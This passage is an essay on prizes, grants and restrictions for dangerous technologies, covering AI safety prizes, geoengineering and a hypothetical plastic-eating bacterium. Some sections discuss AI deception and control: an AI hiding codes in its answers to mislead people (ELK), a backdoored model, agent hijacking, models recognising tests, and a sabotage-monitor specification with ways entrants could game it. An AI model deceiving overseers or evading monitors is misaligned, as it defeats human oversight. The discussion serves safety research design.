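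Few safety goals can be stated formally, as the Riemann hypothesis can. Nobody knows, for example, how to write "this model is honest" in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Prizes have better prospects for the hardware and software around a model. In *AI safety prizes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OscarD (2026) thinks the most promising area is compute verification, meaning ways for outsiders to confirm what a data centre is doing. Cryptographers could compete to prove facts about a computation without revealing its contents. Engineers could compete to build a device that lets a data centre run finished models but not train new ones, and a sponsor could promise to buy a set number of these devices. Such tools would help AI companies check that their rivals had slowed down.

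### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, awarded prizes based on test scores. It asked teams to build systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Such systems are defensive technologies because they protect software against attackers without changing the AI that attackers might use.

Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final, and DARPA (2024) awarded each finalist $2 million. The top three then won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. With a further $1.4 million for putting the systems to use, the awards total $23.9 million. The finalists received the $2 million a year before the final, as well as computing power and AI credits worth $135,000 per team, so they did not have to finance everything themselves.

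Together the finalists found 54 of the organisers' 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per successful task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA also counted 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. In *SoK*, a later analysis of the final, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) counted 25.

#### What the score measured

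The scoring rules rewarded work that would save software developers time. A repair earned three to six points, but proof that a flaw existed earned only one or two. Late entries earned less, and so did teams that submitted many wrong answers. A team that was wrong half the time on a task lost only 6 per cent of its points for that task. Even so, without this penalty the team Theori would have come second and won $1.5 million more.

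Even so, the scores were a poor guide to which team had the best ideas. The winner scored nearly 80 per cent more than the runner-up, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences between teams to reliability. Several systems broke down partway through, perhaps because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. A system that dependably applied standard methods could have finished in the top three. This was not a bad outcome, since reliability is valuable in a defence, but a sponsor hoping for a scientific breakthrough could have paid millions for good engineering instead.

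The repairs show how an entry can pass a test without achieving its aim. An automatic check rebuilt the software, confirmed that the known attack no longer worked and ran the project's own tests. Zhang and colleagues gave the same flaws to two general-purpose repair tools and had experts read every repair that passed this check. The experts rejected 38 per cent of one tool's repairs and 46 per cent of the other's. Some of the rejected repairs stopped an endless loop by capping the number of repetitions, which left the underlying mistake in place, and one changed the colours at the edges of an image. The two highest-placed finalists did better, but 16 to 21 per cent of their repairs were wrong.

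#### What happened to the systems

All seven teams released their systems for anyone to use. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams" more than half a year later. The teams had built them for a cloud environment that the organisers shut down after the final, and the winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines. Chin and colleagues adapted that system to run without the environment and tried it on eight real projects, where it found ten unknown bugs, three of them serious. The technology was useful, but the contest did not reward teams for making it easy to install. A sponsor could fix this by requiring entries to run on an ordinary computer that the judges supply.

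Releasing the systems also created a risk. To prove that a flaw exists, a system must produce an input that triggers it, and an attacker can use the same input. The extra points for repairs favoured defenders, but the published code can find flaws as well as repair them. Other safety research has the same problem. Training models on human feedback, for example, made them less likely to produce harmful answers but also made them much better products. If a result brings both protection and dangerous capabilities forward by two years, the period of exposure stays the same. Sponsors should ask entrants to assess this effect and should be free to pay a winner without publishing everything.

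### Prizes for better tests

A sponsor that lacks a good test can offer a prize for one. The Inverse Scaling Prize, launched in 2022, offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The judges awarded eleven third prizes of $5,000 and no larger prizes. Google researchers soon tried the eleven tasks on a larger model and found that performance kept falling on only four. The contest uncovered real weaknesses, but many disappeared as models grew, a risk for any prize that depends on how current models behave.

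SafeBench, run by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, awarded $250,000 in 2025 to eight sets of safety tests. Two of the top winners were Cybench, which measures a model's hacking skill, and AgentDojo, which tests whether malicious text can hijack an AI agent. Government institutes had begun using both before the judges announced the awards, so the prize deserves little credit for their adoption. Anyone who wants a better hacking model can also use Cybench, by training the model towards a higher score.

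### Paying for ideas

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, offered prizes for work on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. Suppose a thief steals a diamond and hacks the security camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. An AI trained to predict the camera's footage may have worked out that the diamond is gone, but its training may also have taught it to give whatever answer a person watching the video would believe. ARC wanted a training method that would make the AI answer truthfully.

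In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) used counterexamples to judge entries because it could not test them on a real system. It listed every situation it knew of in which existing methods would fail and offered $5,000 for any method that could handle them all, even if ARC could then think of a new situation that defeated it. A method that ARC had not considered could win $50,000 if it seemed promising enough or if defeating it took a new idea. When ARC published a new counterexample during the contest, later entries had to handle that as well.

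The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its ELK prize and gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000. ARC's *ELK prize results* explains how the main proposals could fail. Many entrants suggested rewarding the AI for answers that help a second AI, reasoning that true answers should be useful. ARC replied that the first AI could hide a code in its answers, making them useful to the second AI but misleading to people.

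The judges were pleased with the entries' quality, but most covered approaches ARC had already considered. The judges also admitted making "fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. ARC's later work on the problem focused on a different question, how to formalise the assumption that things are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. It is unclear how much the entries contributed to this work. The contest may have been more valuable for teaching people about the problem, which ARC had said was a major purpose.

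Experts can also award prizes for existing work, which avoids the need to define success in advance. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) describes awards of $27,000 in July and another $48,000 in September for research on corrigibility, the tendency of an AI to accept correction. About two dozen researchers shared the money, including one who received $14,000 for a way to construct goals that accept updates. Harms planned to award more than $60,000 in December. Retrospective prizes can encourage new work only if researchers expect more prizes, and Harms wants future awards to be "regular, predictable, and large". So far, the awards have depended on one person's judgement and uncertain funding.

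A sponsor can sometimes avoid the need for judgement in awarding a prize by hiding an answer it already knows. OscarD mentions a $50,000 contest, run by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, to find the secret trigger in a model that Jane Street had tampered with. The judges could check an answer almost instantly. But a method that finds a planted trigger may not find a fault that arose by accident, and in a real model nobody has a known answer to check the results against.

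### When AI writes the entries

AI has made it much easier to write a plausible entry, but an expert still has to read it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had this problem with their bug bounty, a standing offer to pay anyone who reported a security flaw. In January 2026 they received seven reports within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead, had tried requiring people to disclose their use of AI, banning offenders and shaming them in public. Disclosure worked for only three or four reports, and banned users could open new accounts, according to LWN. Curl ended the bounty in January.

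A ban on AI would have been a mistake even if Stenberg could have enforced it. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes.

People can have a strong incentive to flood a large prize with entries. Suppose an AI-written entry costs $10 to produce and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning $1 million. The entrant gains $90 on average. If a judge spends two hours on the entry at $100 an hour, the sponsor loses $200. Judging 5,000 such entries would cost the sponsor as much as the prize itself and take one judge more than five years of working time.

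A $500 deposit, refunded if the judges consider the entry serious, would make these submissions unprofitable. The sponsor could waive it for people who cannot afford it but have somebody to vouch for them. Where software can test entries, it should reject the failures before anyone reads them. OscarD suggests that advanced AI could eventually help evaluate entries, which would reduce the cost but also let entrants practise on a similar AI until they learned what it rated highly.

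### Prizes and salaries

Suppose an experienced safety researcher could earn $1 million a year at an AI company. The average full prize in ARC's contest was about $7,800, or two days' pay at that rate. That is enough to reward someone for writing up an idea, but it will not persuade anyone to turn down a job. If a serious attempt takes two such researchers a year, five teams would give up $10 million in pay. With a combined 40 per cent chance of success, they would need a prize of at least $25 million to break even on average.

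Recognition can make up for some of the difference. A commenter on OscarD's post thought that very well-paid essay prizes had produced disappointing work, while a book review contest with much less money was good at finding talented writers. That is one person's impression, but medals also attracted more invention than cash did in the farm machinery prizes. OscarD suggests restricting some prizes to people outside the leading AI companies, because cash matters more to academics and non-profit staff. That would make the money go further but exclude many people with access to the most advanced models.

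OscarD also argues that prizes suit donors whose investments are growing fast, because they can keep the money invested until somebody wins. But a later payment has to be larger to attract the same teams, which reduces this advantage.

### Grants for AI safety

For much of AI safety, sponsors can describe the problem and find capable researchers but cannot specify a solution, which favours grants. In its first round, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project gave £27 million to 60 research projects in eight countries (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*), an average of £450,000 each, which is enough to employ a small team. At the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, a grant pays five researchers to work full time for two years on whether AI models can tell when they are being tested (ELLIS Institute, 2026). A small team can hardly do that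 on the hope of a prize. Their findings will also matter to prize designers, because a model that recognises the judges' test may behave well only during it.

The Alignment Project cost somewhat more than the prizes in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. The challenge led to seven systems that attempted the same measurable task, while the Alignment Project supports 60 different lines of work and may get nothing usable from many of them. The Alignment Project is probably the better way to spend money in a field where nobody yet knows which approach will work. It also leaves researchers free to share failures and partial results.

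One drawback is that some of the money comes from the companies whose products the researchers study. OpenAI committed about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped finance the AI Safety Fund, a grant programme of more than $10 million described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Even if an independent panel chooses the projects, researchers who hope for another grant may hesitate to criticise a funder.

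### A sample prize specification

OscarD's suggestions include a prize for AI control, which means limiting the harm an AI can do even if it is trying to cause harm. Entrants would build a monitor that uses a weaker, trusted model to watch a stronger AI agent and flag sabotage. The rules below develop that idea with illustrative numbers.

| Part of the specification | Rule |
|---|---|
| Task | Read the record of an agent's work on a software project and flag sabotage |
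| Threshold | Catch at least 95% of sabotaged runs and wrongly flag no more than 1% of honest ones |
| Cost limit | Use no more than 5% of the computing power that the agent uses |
| Hidden tests | 1,000 sabotaged and 1,000 honest runs, from agents the entrants have never seen, with a third of the sabotage unlike any public example |
| Adversarial review | For eight weeks, outside specialists with full access to the monitor try to defeat it, earning $50,000 for each new method that succeeds more than half the time. Three such methods disqualify the entry |
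| Payment | $500,000 each to six promising teams after a public trial, then $5 million for passing the hidden tests, $5 million for surviving the review and $7 million after a year of successful use by two AI developers |

The payments total $20 million. The early ones help teams without capital, and the last one gives the winner a reason to make the monitor easy to install. The AI Cyber Challenge offered no such incentive before its final.

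#### How entrants could still game it

Some entries would pass a 95 per cent threshold by luck. A monitor that really catches 94 per cent of sabotage has about a 10 per cent chance of scoring 95 per cent or more on 1,000 runs. If 50 teams submit monitors of that quality, at least one is almost certain to pass. Requiring each monitor to pass three separate hidden tests lowers the chance that any of the 50 succeeds to about 5 per cent. A monitor that really catches 96 per cent would still pass all three about 86 per cent of the time.

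More hidden tests would not help if the same clue gave away the sabotage in all of them. The organisers have to create the sabotage, probably by instructing an agent to misbehave, and an agent following such instructions may write in a recognisable way. A monitor could learn to detect that style and score very well, then miss an agent that sabotages its work for reasons of its own. Entrants might not realise that their monitor was doing this. The organisers could reduce the problem by producing sabotage in several unrelated ways, including having people write some of it.

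The threshold is also less strict than it looks. If one run in 10,000 involves sabotage in ordinary use, a monitor that just meets the standard will raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. Staff would soon ignore the alarms. A limit of 1 false alarm in 10,000 honest runs would be far more useful, but the organisers would need tens of thousands of honest runs to test whether a monitor meets it.

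Reviewers could also have a financial reason to hide what they find. A specialist who finds three ways to defeat the monitor might earn more by selling them quietly to the entrant than by reporting them for $150,000, since $12 million in later payments depends on the result. The sponsor could hire two review teams that do not know each other's identity and pay a bonus for any method that only one of them reports.

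Finally, the two developers could run the monitor only on trivial work, where a year would pass without trouble because there was nothing to catch. The rules should therefore specify what share of the developers' agents the monitor must watch, and the organisers should secretly insert sabotage during the year. The organisers should also repeat the hidden tests with the newest agents before making the last payment, because a monitor that can supervise this year's models may fail with next year's.

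## When restrictions hold and how the tools combine

A prize can take years to produce a safeguard, which may come too late unless something holds back the dangerous technology in the meantime. Sandberg reviewed more than a dozen attempts to do that, from Canada's ban on margarine to the control of nuclear weapons. He found none that was watertight, but three conditions favoured success:

- The technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or its use is obvious.
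- Few people want it.
- A single body makes and enforces the decision.

Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when they have strong reasons to want it, and when many regulators, developers or customers are involved.

Sandberg adds that it is easier to restrict research than use, because most researchers work openly and depend on funding and reputation. Drug prohibition drastically reduced scientific research into the drugs, but production and use remained widespread and criminals kept inventing new varieties. A restriction like that mainly stops the people who might have found ways to reduce the harm.

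### Encryption, lasers, cloning and secret patents

In the 1990s the United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, fearing that criminals and foreign powers would use it. The restriction met none of the three conditions. Anyone could copy the software across a border, online trade created a large demand for it, and no single authority controlled the internet. The controls largely failed, which was probably fortunate, because a successful ban would have delayed a technology that protects people against theft and surveillance.

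The ban on blinding laser weapons has done much better. States agreed a protocol in 1995 that forbids weapons designed to blind people, and it came into force in 1998. The Red Cross called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon of military interest that nobody had yet used in battle. A laboratory could develop such a laser in secret, but an army that used one could hardly hide the victims, and few armies seem to want such a weapon. Some armies have developed lasers that dazzle people or blind sensors, which may partly get around the protocol.

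Most countries banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep. Sandberg thinks the restriction has succeeded simply because very few people want to clone a child.

Secrecy orders restrained inventions that people did want. The United States Patent and Trademark Office can withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention. It issued more than 11,000 such orders during the Second World War and lifted them together when the war ended. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross found that the orders appear to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. They also hindered commercial use and later inventions that would have built on the secret ones. Firms that received orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960.

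Longer secrecy may have reduced follow-on invention more. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), citing an earlier version of Gross's study, reports that secret patents filed in 1945 were cited by later patents 15 per cent more often than those filed in 1940. The 1945 inventions were secret for months, while the 1940 ones were secret for up to five years. But wartime priorities changed, so the 1945 inventions may also have been more useful in peacetime. A government wants fewer follow-on inventions when it restricts a dangerous technology, but the same effect is seriously harmful if the order covers a defence.

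| Restriction | Visible infrastructure or obvious use | Weak demand | Single point of enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports | No | No | No | Largely failed |
| Blinding lasers | Obvious use | Yes | No | Held, with partial workarounds |
| Human cloning | No | Yes | No | Held |
| Secret patents | Varies | No | Yes | Hid inventions and slowed later work |

These cases cannot properly test Sandberg's conditions, because he derived the conditions from them. They suggest, however, that a restriction can hold without meeting all three. Online gambling is also evidence that a single point of enforcement helps where demand is strong. In 2006 Congress stopped American banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. Some people got around the law, but Sandberg credits it with preventing the growth of a market aimed at Americans.

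### Successes that leave little to see

A ban on something nobody wants will look successful even if it changes nothing. The 1977 treaty against hostile environmental modification prohibits large-scale military use of weather modification. No army has a useful weather weapon today, but cloud seeding was already unreliable when the United States tried it in Vietnam, so armies might have lost interest even without the treaty.

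A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort the record. Suppose 20 technologies are banned, and few people want half of them. Without the bans, nine of the unwanted technologies and one of the wanted ones would have stayed undeveloped. The bans stop two more of the wanted ones. Twelve of the 20 technologies are then undeveloped, so the bans appear to have a 60 per cent success rate, but only two of the 20 bans, or 10 per cent, changed the outcome.

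The record can also omit real successes. If a funder quietly turns down a dangerous proposal, or an invention stays secret permanently, historians may never learn that there was anything to stop. Adding five such cases to the example raises the true success rate to 7 in 25, or 28 per cent. Nobody knows how large either error is in practice. The most informative cases are therefore technologies that many people wanted and knew how to build, and few of the successes are of this kind.

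### Climate engineering

Climate engineering is a more independent test of Sandberg's conditions because he did not use it to derive them. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed that no climate engineering that might affect biodiversity should take place without an adequate scientific basis and proper consideration of the risks. The text, given in the Convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, exempts small-scale scientific studies in "a controlled setting".

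The restriction has conditions for ending it, but nobody is assigned to judge whether they have been met. Enforcement is also weak. A later decision, available from the treaty database InforMEA, notes that very few countries had reported taking any measures. The parties reaffirmed the restriction in 2024, according to ETC Group (2024), a campaign group that opposes climate engineering. The group also reports that an objection from Saudi Arabia alone removed another paragraph from the decision.

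Hundreds of researchers had called for an end to public funding of research on solar geoengineering (methods that reflect sunlight away from the Earth), but demand for it has grown. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a summit on deliberate climate intervention that more than 250 people attended in Reykjavik in October 2026. By then Britain had become the largest funder of solar geoengineering research through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), according to SRM360.

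#### The British experiments

ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* describes a £56.8 million programme with 22 research teams and five outdoor experiments. The first began in northern Canada in January 2026. Researchers pump seawater onto Arctic ice in winter so that it freezes and thickens the ice. They are starting with 0.1 square kilometres and may expand to up to 1 square kilometre. A second team will spray seawater over the Great Barrier Reef to see whether the spray makes clouds more reflective.

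The other three experiments were still in technical design and site scouting in April, according to *Exploring Climate Cooling* (Symes, 2026). One would use drones to charge a patch of fog about the size of a football field. Another would carry milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere in a sealed container and bring it back. The third would spray seawater in Britain, no earlier than 2028.

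Each experiment's effects must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. Independent experts assess the environmental and legal risks, and ARIA publishes their findings. After the team has consulted local people, an oversight committee makes a recommendation and the chief executive decides. ARIA must explain any departure from the committee's advice. In a letter of 9 December 2025, the committee recommended approving the ice experiment if ARIA confirmed that the team had complied with the law, including on Indigenous rights (ARIA, 2025). The chief executive replied nine days later (ARIA, *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series*, 2025).

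ETC Group's *ARIA The UK's Dubious 'Deeptech' Agency* argues that such experiments defy international moratoria, and criticises ARIA's exemption from Britain's freedom of information law. The first charge depends on whether open ice or sky counts as a controlled setting. The experiments are small, and ARIA's limits serve much the same purpose as the moratoria's exemption for controlled settings, though a strict reader could say that only a laboratory qualifies. The second charge is stronger, because outsiders see only the documents that ARIA chooses to publish or has promised to publish.

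Symes, who directs the programme, replies that avoiding research would leave the world at risk of using these methods without evidence or public scrutiny. Private investment makes that risk more plausible. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) describes a start-up that hopes to sell to governments and has raised about as much as ARIA's whole programme is worth. If Britain withdrew its money, private work could continue with fewer public conditions.

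#### How the conditions apply

Cooling the whole planet with reflective particles would probably require many flights into the stratosphere for years, which would be hard to hide. A small test is much easier to hide. Demand is rising, and no single body can decide for everyone. Sandberg's conditions therefore suggest that countries could detect large-scale use and put pressure on whoever was responsible, but would struggle to stop research.

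ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three crisis simulations in which 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other interested parties. None of the groups could agree on how to govern the use of reflective particles in the stratosphere. Players exploited the unclear boundary between research and deployment to protect their countries' experiments, and often overlooked the scientists. Role-playing is weak evidence of what real governments would do, but the dispute over ARIA's own experiments shows that the unclear boundary is already a problem.

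### Why agreement tends to come late

Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, explains why countries rarely agree on strong rules while a technology is new. They are unsure of its effects, and only a few of them have it. Those that have it want freedom to use it, while the others want protection or a share of the benefits. As the technology spreads and people understand it better, countries' interests move closer together and agreement becomes easier. By then, however, industries, laws and habits have grown up around the technology, and the rules countries agree on mostly match what they already do.

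This adds a political problem to the Collingridge dilemma. Even a government that recognised a danger early might be unable to persuade others to act.

Rabitz's example of a mature technology is nuclear power, which 32 countries now use. Within a year of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, countries had adopted two treaties, one on reporting accidents and one on helping with the response, but neither dealt with preventing accidents. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety made existing voluntary standards binding but provided only weak arrangements for review and compliance. Synthetic biology, by contrast, is at an early stage. Little locks countries into using it, and few binding rules have been made specifically for it.

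The theory is persuasive about nuclear safety, but it depends on the judgement that countries would have adopted better rules without lock-in, which nobody can observe. The ban on blinding lasers is an exception. Countries were able to make it binding before any army had used the weapon, probably because demand for such lasers was weak. Rabitz also accepts that countries may overcome opposing interests by trading concessions on unrelated issues.

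Rabitz finds that later treaties tend to build on early voluntary rules, so these rules deserve more care than they usually get. An expiry date helps by making people reconsider a rule before everyone has adapted to it.

### Where AI fits

Companies train the most capable AI models in very large data centres, using advanced chips that only a few firms can make. People who think governments could restrict AI base their argument on these facts. Inspectors can find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, and exporting countries can refuse to supply the chips.

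Sceptics point out that a finished model is a file. If somebody steals or publishes it, anyone can copy it, as people copied encryption software, and no government can recall it. Supporters of restrictions reply that anyone who copies a model still needs chips to run it. That is a good answer if the danger comes from thousands of AI agents working together, but a poor one if a single copy could help somebody make a weapon.

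Training may also become easier to hide. If, for illustration, the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, work that now requires a 100-megawatt data centre would need only about 100 kilowatts in ten years. A restriction on that ability would have to cover thousands of ordinary server rooms. Any steady improvement in efficiency limits how long large data centres remain a useful point of control.

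AI fits Sandberg's other conditions poorly. Demand for AI is enormous, and no authority governs both the United States and China. The companies that endorsed a slowdown in 2026 did not create one either.

A rule is easier to enforce when only a few companies and countries are at the frontier, because there are fewer places to enforce it. But Rabitz expects this concentration to make an international agreement harder to reach, because the leading countries have more to lose from strict rules than the others do. Waiting for AI to spread more evenly might make agreement easier but enforcement much harder. The best opportunity is probably to restrict the training of a dangerous model before anybody can copy it, and to use the time gained to build protection.

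### Joining the tools

Each of the four tools can cover a weakness in another. A horizon scan identifies the danger and sets a trigger, an observable event that requires a response. A short voluntary pause can begin within weeks but becomes less reliable the longer it lasts, so funding rules, which take longer to write, can later replace it. Grants and prizes pay for a safeguard, and the pause ends when that safeguard passes a test.

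People prepare these tools in a different order from the one in which they use them. They should write the test before the pause begins, so that researchers know what would end it, and start funding the safeguard on the first day of the pause.

### A worked example

Suppose eight laboratories, all in one country, are engineering a marine bacterium to digest plastic. It could clean harbours and beaches, but if it spread uncontrollably, it might eat fishing nets, boat fittings and the insulation on undersea cables. The safeguard is an off switch, a genetic change that kills the bacterium unless someone supplies a nutrient that seawater lacks.

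A restriction can rely for a time on the small number of laboratories and on the public money they all receive, though one laboratory has a private backer who might replace that money. It cannot rely on visible infrastructure, because the laboratories need no large or unusual equipment.

The chief executive of the national research funder makes the decision. As at ARIA, an independent committee gives advice, and the chief executive must publish reasons if they reject it.

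| Date | Step | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | A scan sets the trigger | A plastic-eating strain survives for 30 days in untreated seawater |
| 1 September 2027 | A laboratory reports such a strain | The chief executive has 30 days to respond publicly |
| 1 October 2027 | The laboratories begin a voluntary pause | No releases and no work to help the bacterium survive at sea. Work on off switches continues. Expires on 31 March 2028 |
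| 1 October 2027 | The funder pays for the safeguard | £8 million in grants to four teams, and a £20 million prize for passing the test |
| 1 April 2028 | A funding rule replaces the pause | No public money for the paused work. Expires on 31 March 2030 |
| 1 January 2030 | An off switch passes the test | The chief executive has until 31 January to lift the restriction for strains that carry it |

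The chief executive may renew the funding rule once, for a year, but only after publishing the evidence that the danger remains.

#### The test for lifting the restriction

An off switch required to fail in no more than one cell in 100 million could still leave 10 million survivors in 1,000 litres of dense culture, which can contain 10¹⁵ cells. Any of those survivors might start a new population.

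The test therefore requires two switches that depend on different nutrients. If each fails in one cell in 100 million and the failures are independent, both fail in one cell in 10¹⁶. The same release would then leave an average of 0.1 survivors, which still means about a 10 per cent chance that at least one cell survives. The first releases should be no larger than 10 litres, which would reduce that chance to about 0.1 per cent.

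Measuring the combined failure rate directly would require more than 10,000 litres of culture, so two laboratories independent of the entrants test each switch with the other disabled. They repeat the tests after several hundred generations, because mutations can break a switch. They also look for any single mutation that defeats both switches, since the true combined failure rate would then be far higher than the calculated one.

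#### If one link fails

We assume the laboratories were a year away from a release when the pause began. With no intervention, the first release would come in October 2028, and ordinary research would produce the off switches in October 2031. With the special funding, the switches would come sooner, 27 months after the funding starts. The last column gives the gap between the first release and the switches.

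| What fails | First release without the switches | Switches ready | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | January 2030 | 0 |
| Grants and prize | April 2031 | October 2031 | 6 |
| Funding rule | April 2029 | January 2030 | 9 |
| Voluntary pause | October 2028 | January 2030 | 15 |
| Scan | October 2028 | January 2031 | 27 |
| Everything | October 2028 | October 2031 | 36 |

If the pause fails, the laboratory with the private backer releases its strain on the original date, and the restraint of the other seven achieves nothing. If only the funding rule fails, that laboratory keeps to the pause and then resumes with private money, six months behind schedule. If the scan fails, the funder learns of the danger only from the release and starts paying for the switches a year late.

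The failure of the grants and prize does limited harm only because the example assumes that somebody would eventually develop the switches anyway. If nobody had a commercial reason to do so, the exposure that began in April 2031 would continue indefinitely. The chief executive can reduce this risk by reviewing the teams' progress in early 2029, while there is still a year to change the approach or fund different teams.

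A faulty test could be worse than any of these, because the laboratories would release the bacterium believing it was safe. Starting with small releases in an enclosed harbour would limit the damage only if the bacterium stayed there. ARIA's rule that effects must be reversible is harder to satisfy with a bacterium than with fog, because the bacterium reproduces.

The chief executive might also do nothing after the switches pass, in which case the funding rule would expire on 31 March 2030, two months later than necessary. Without an expiry date, the delay could last for years, as it did for American fetal research. But expiry would also let laboratories release strains without the switches, so by then the government should have made the switches a legal requirement for any release.
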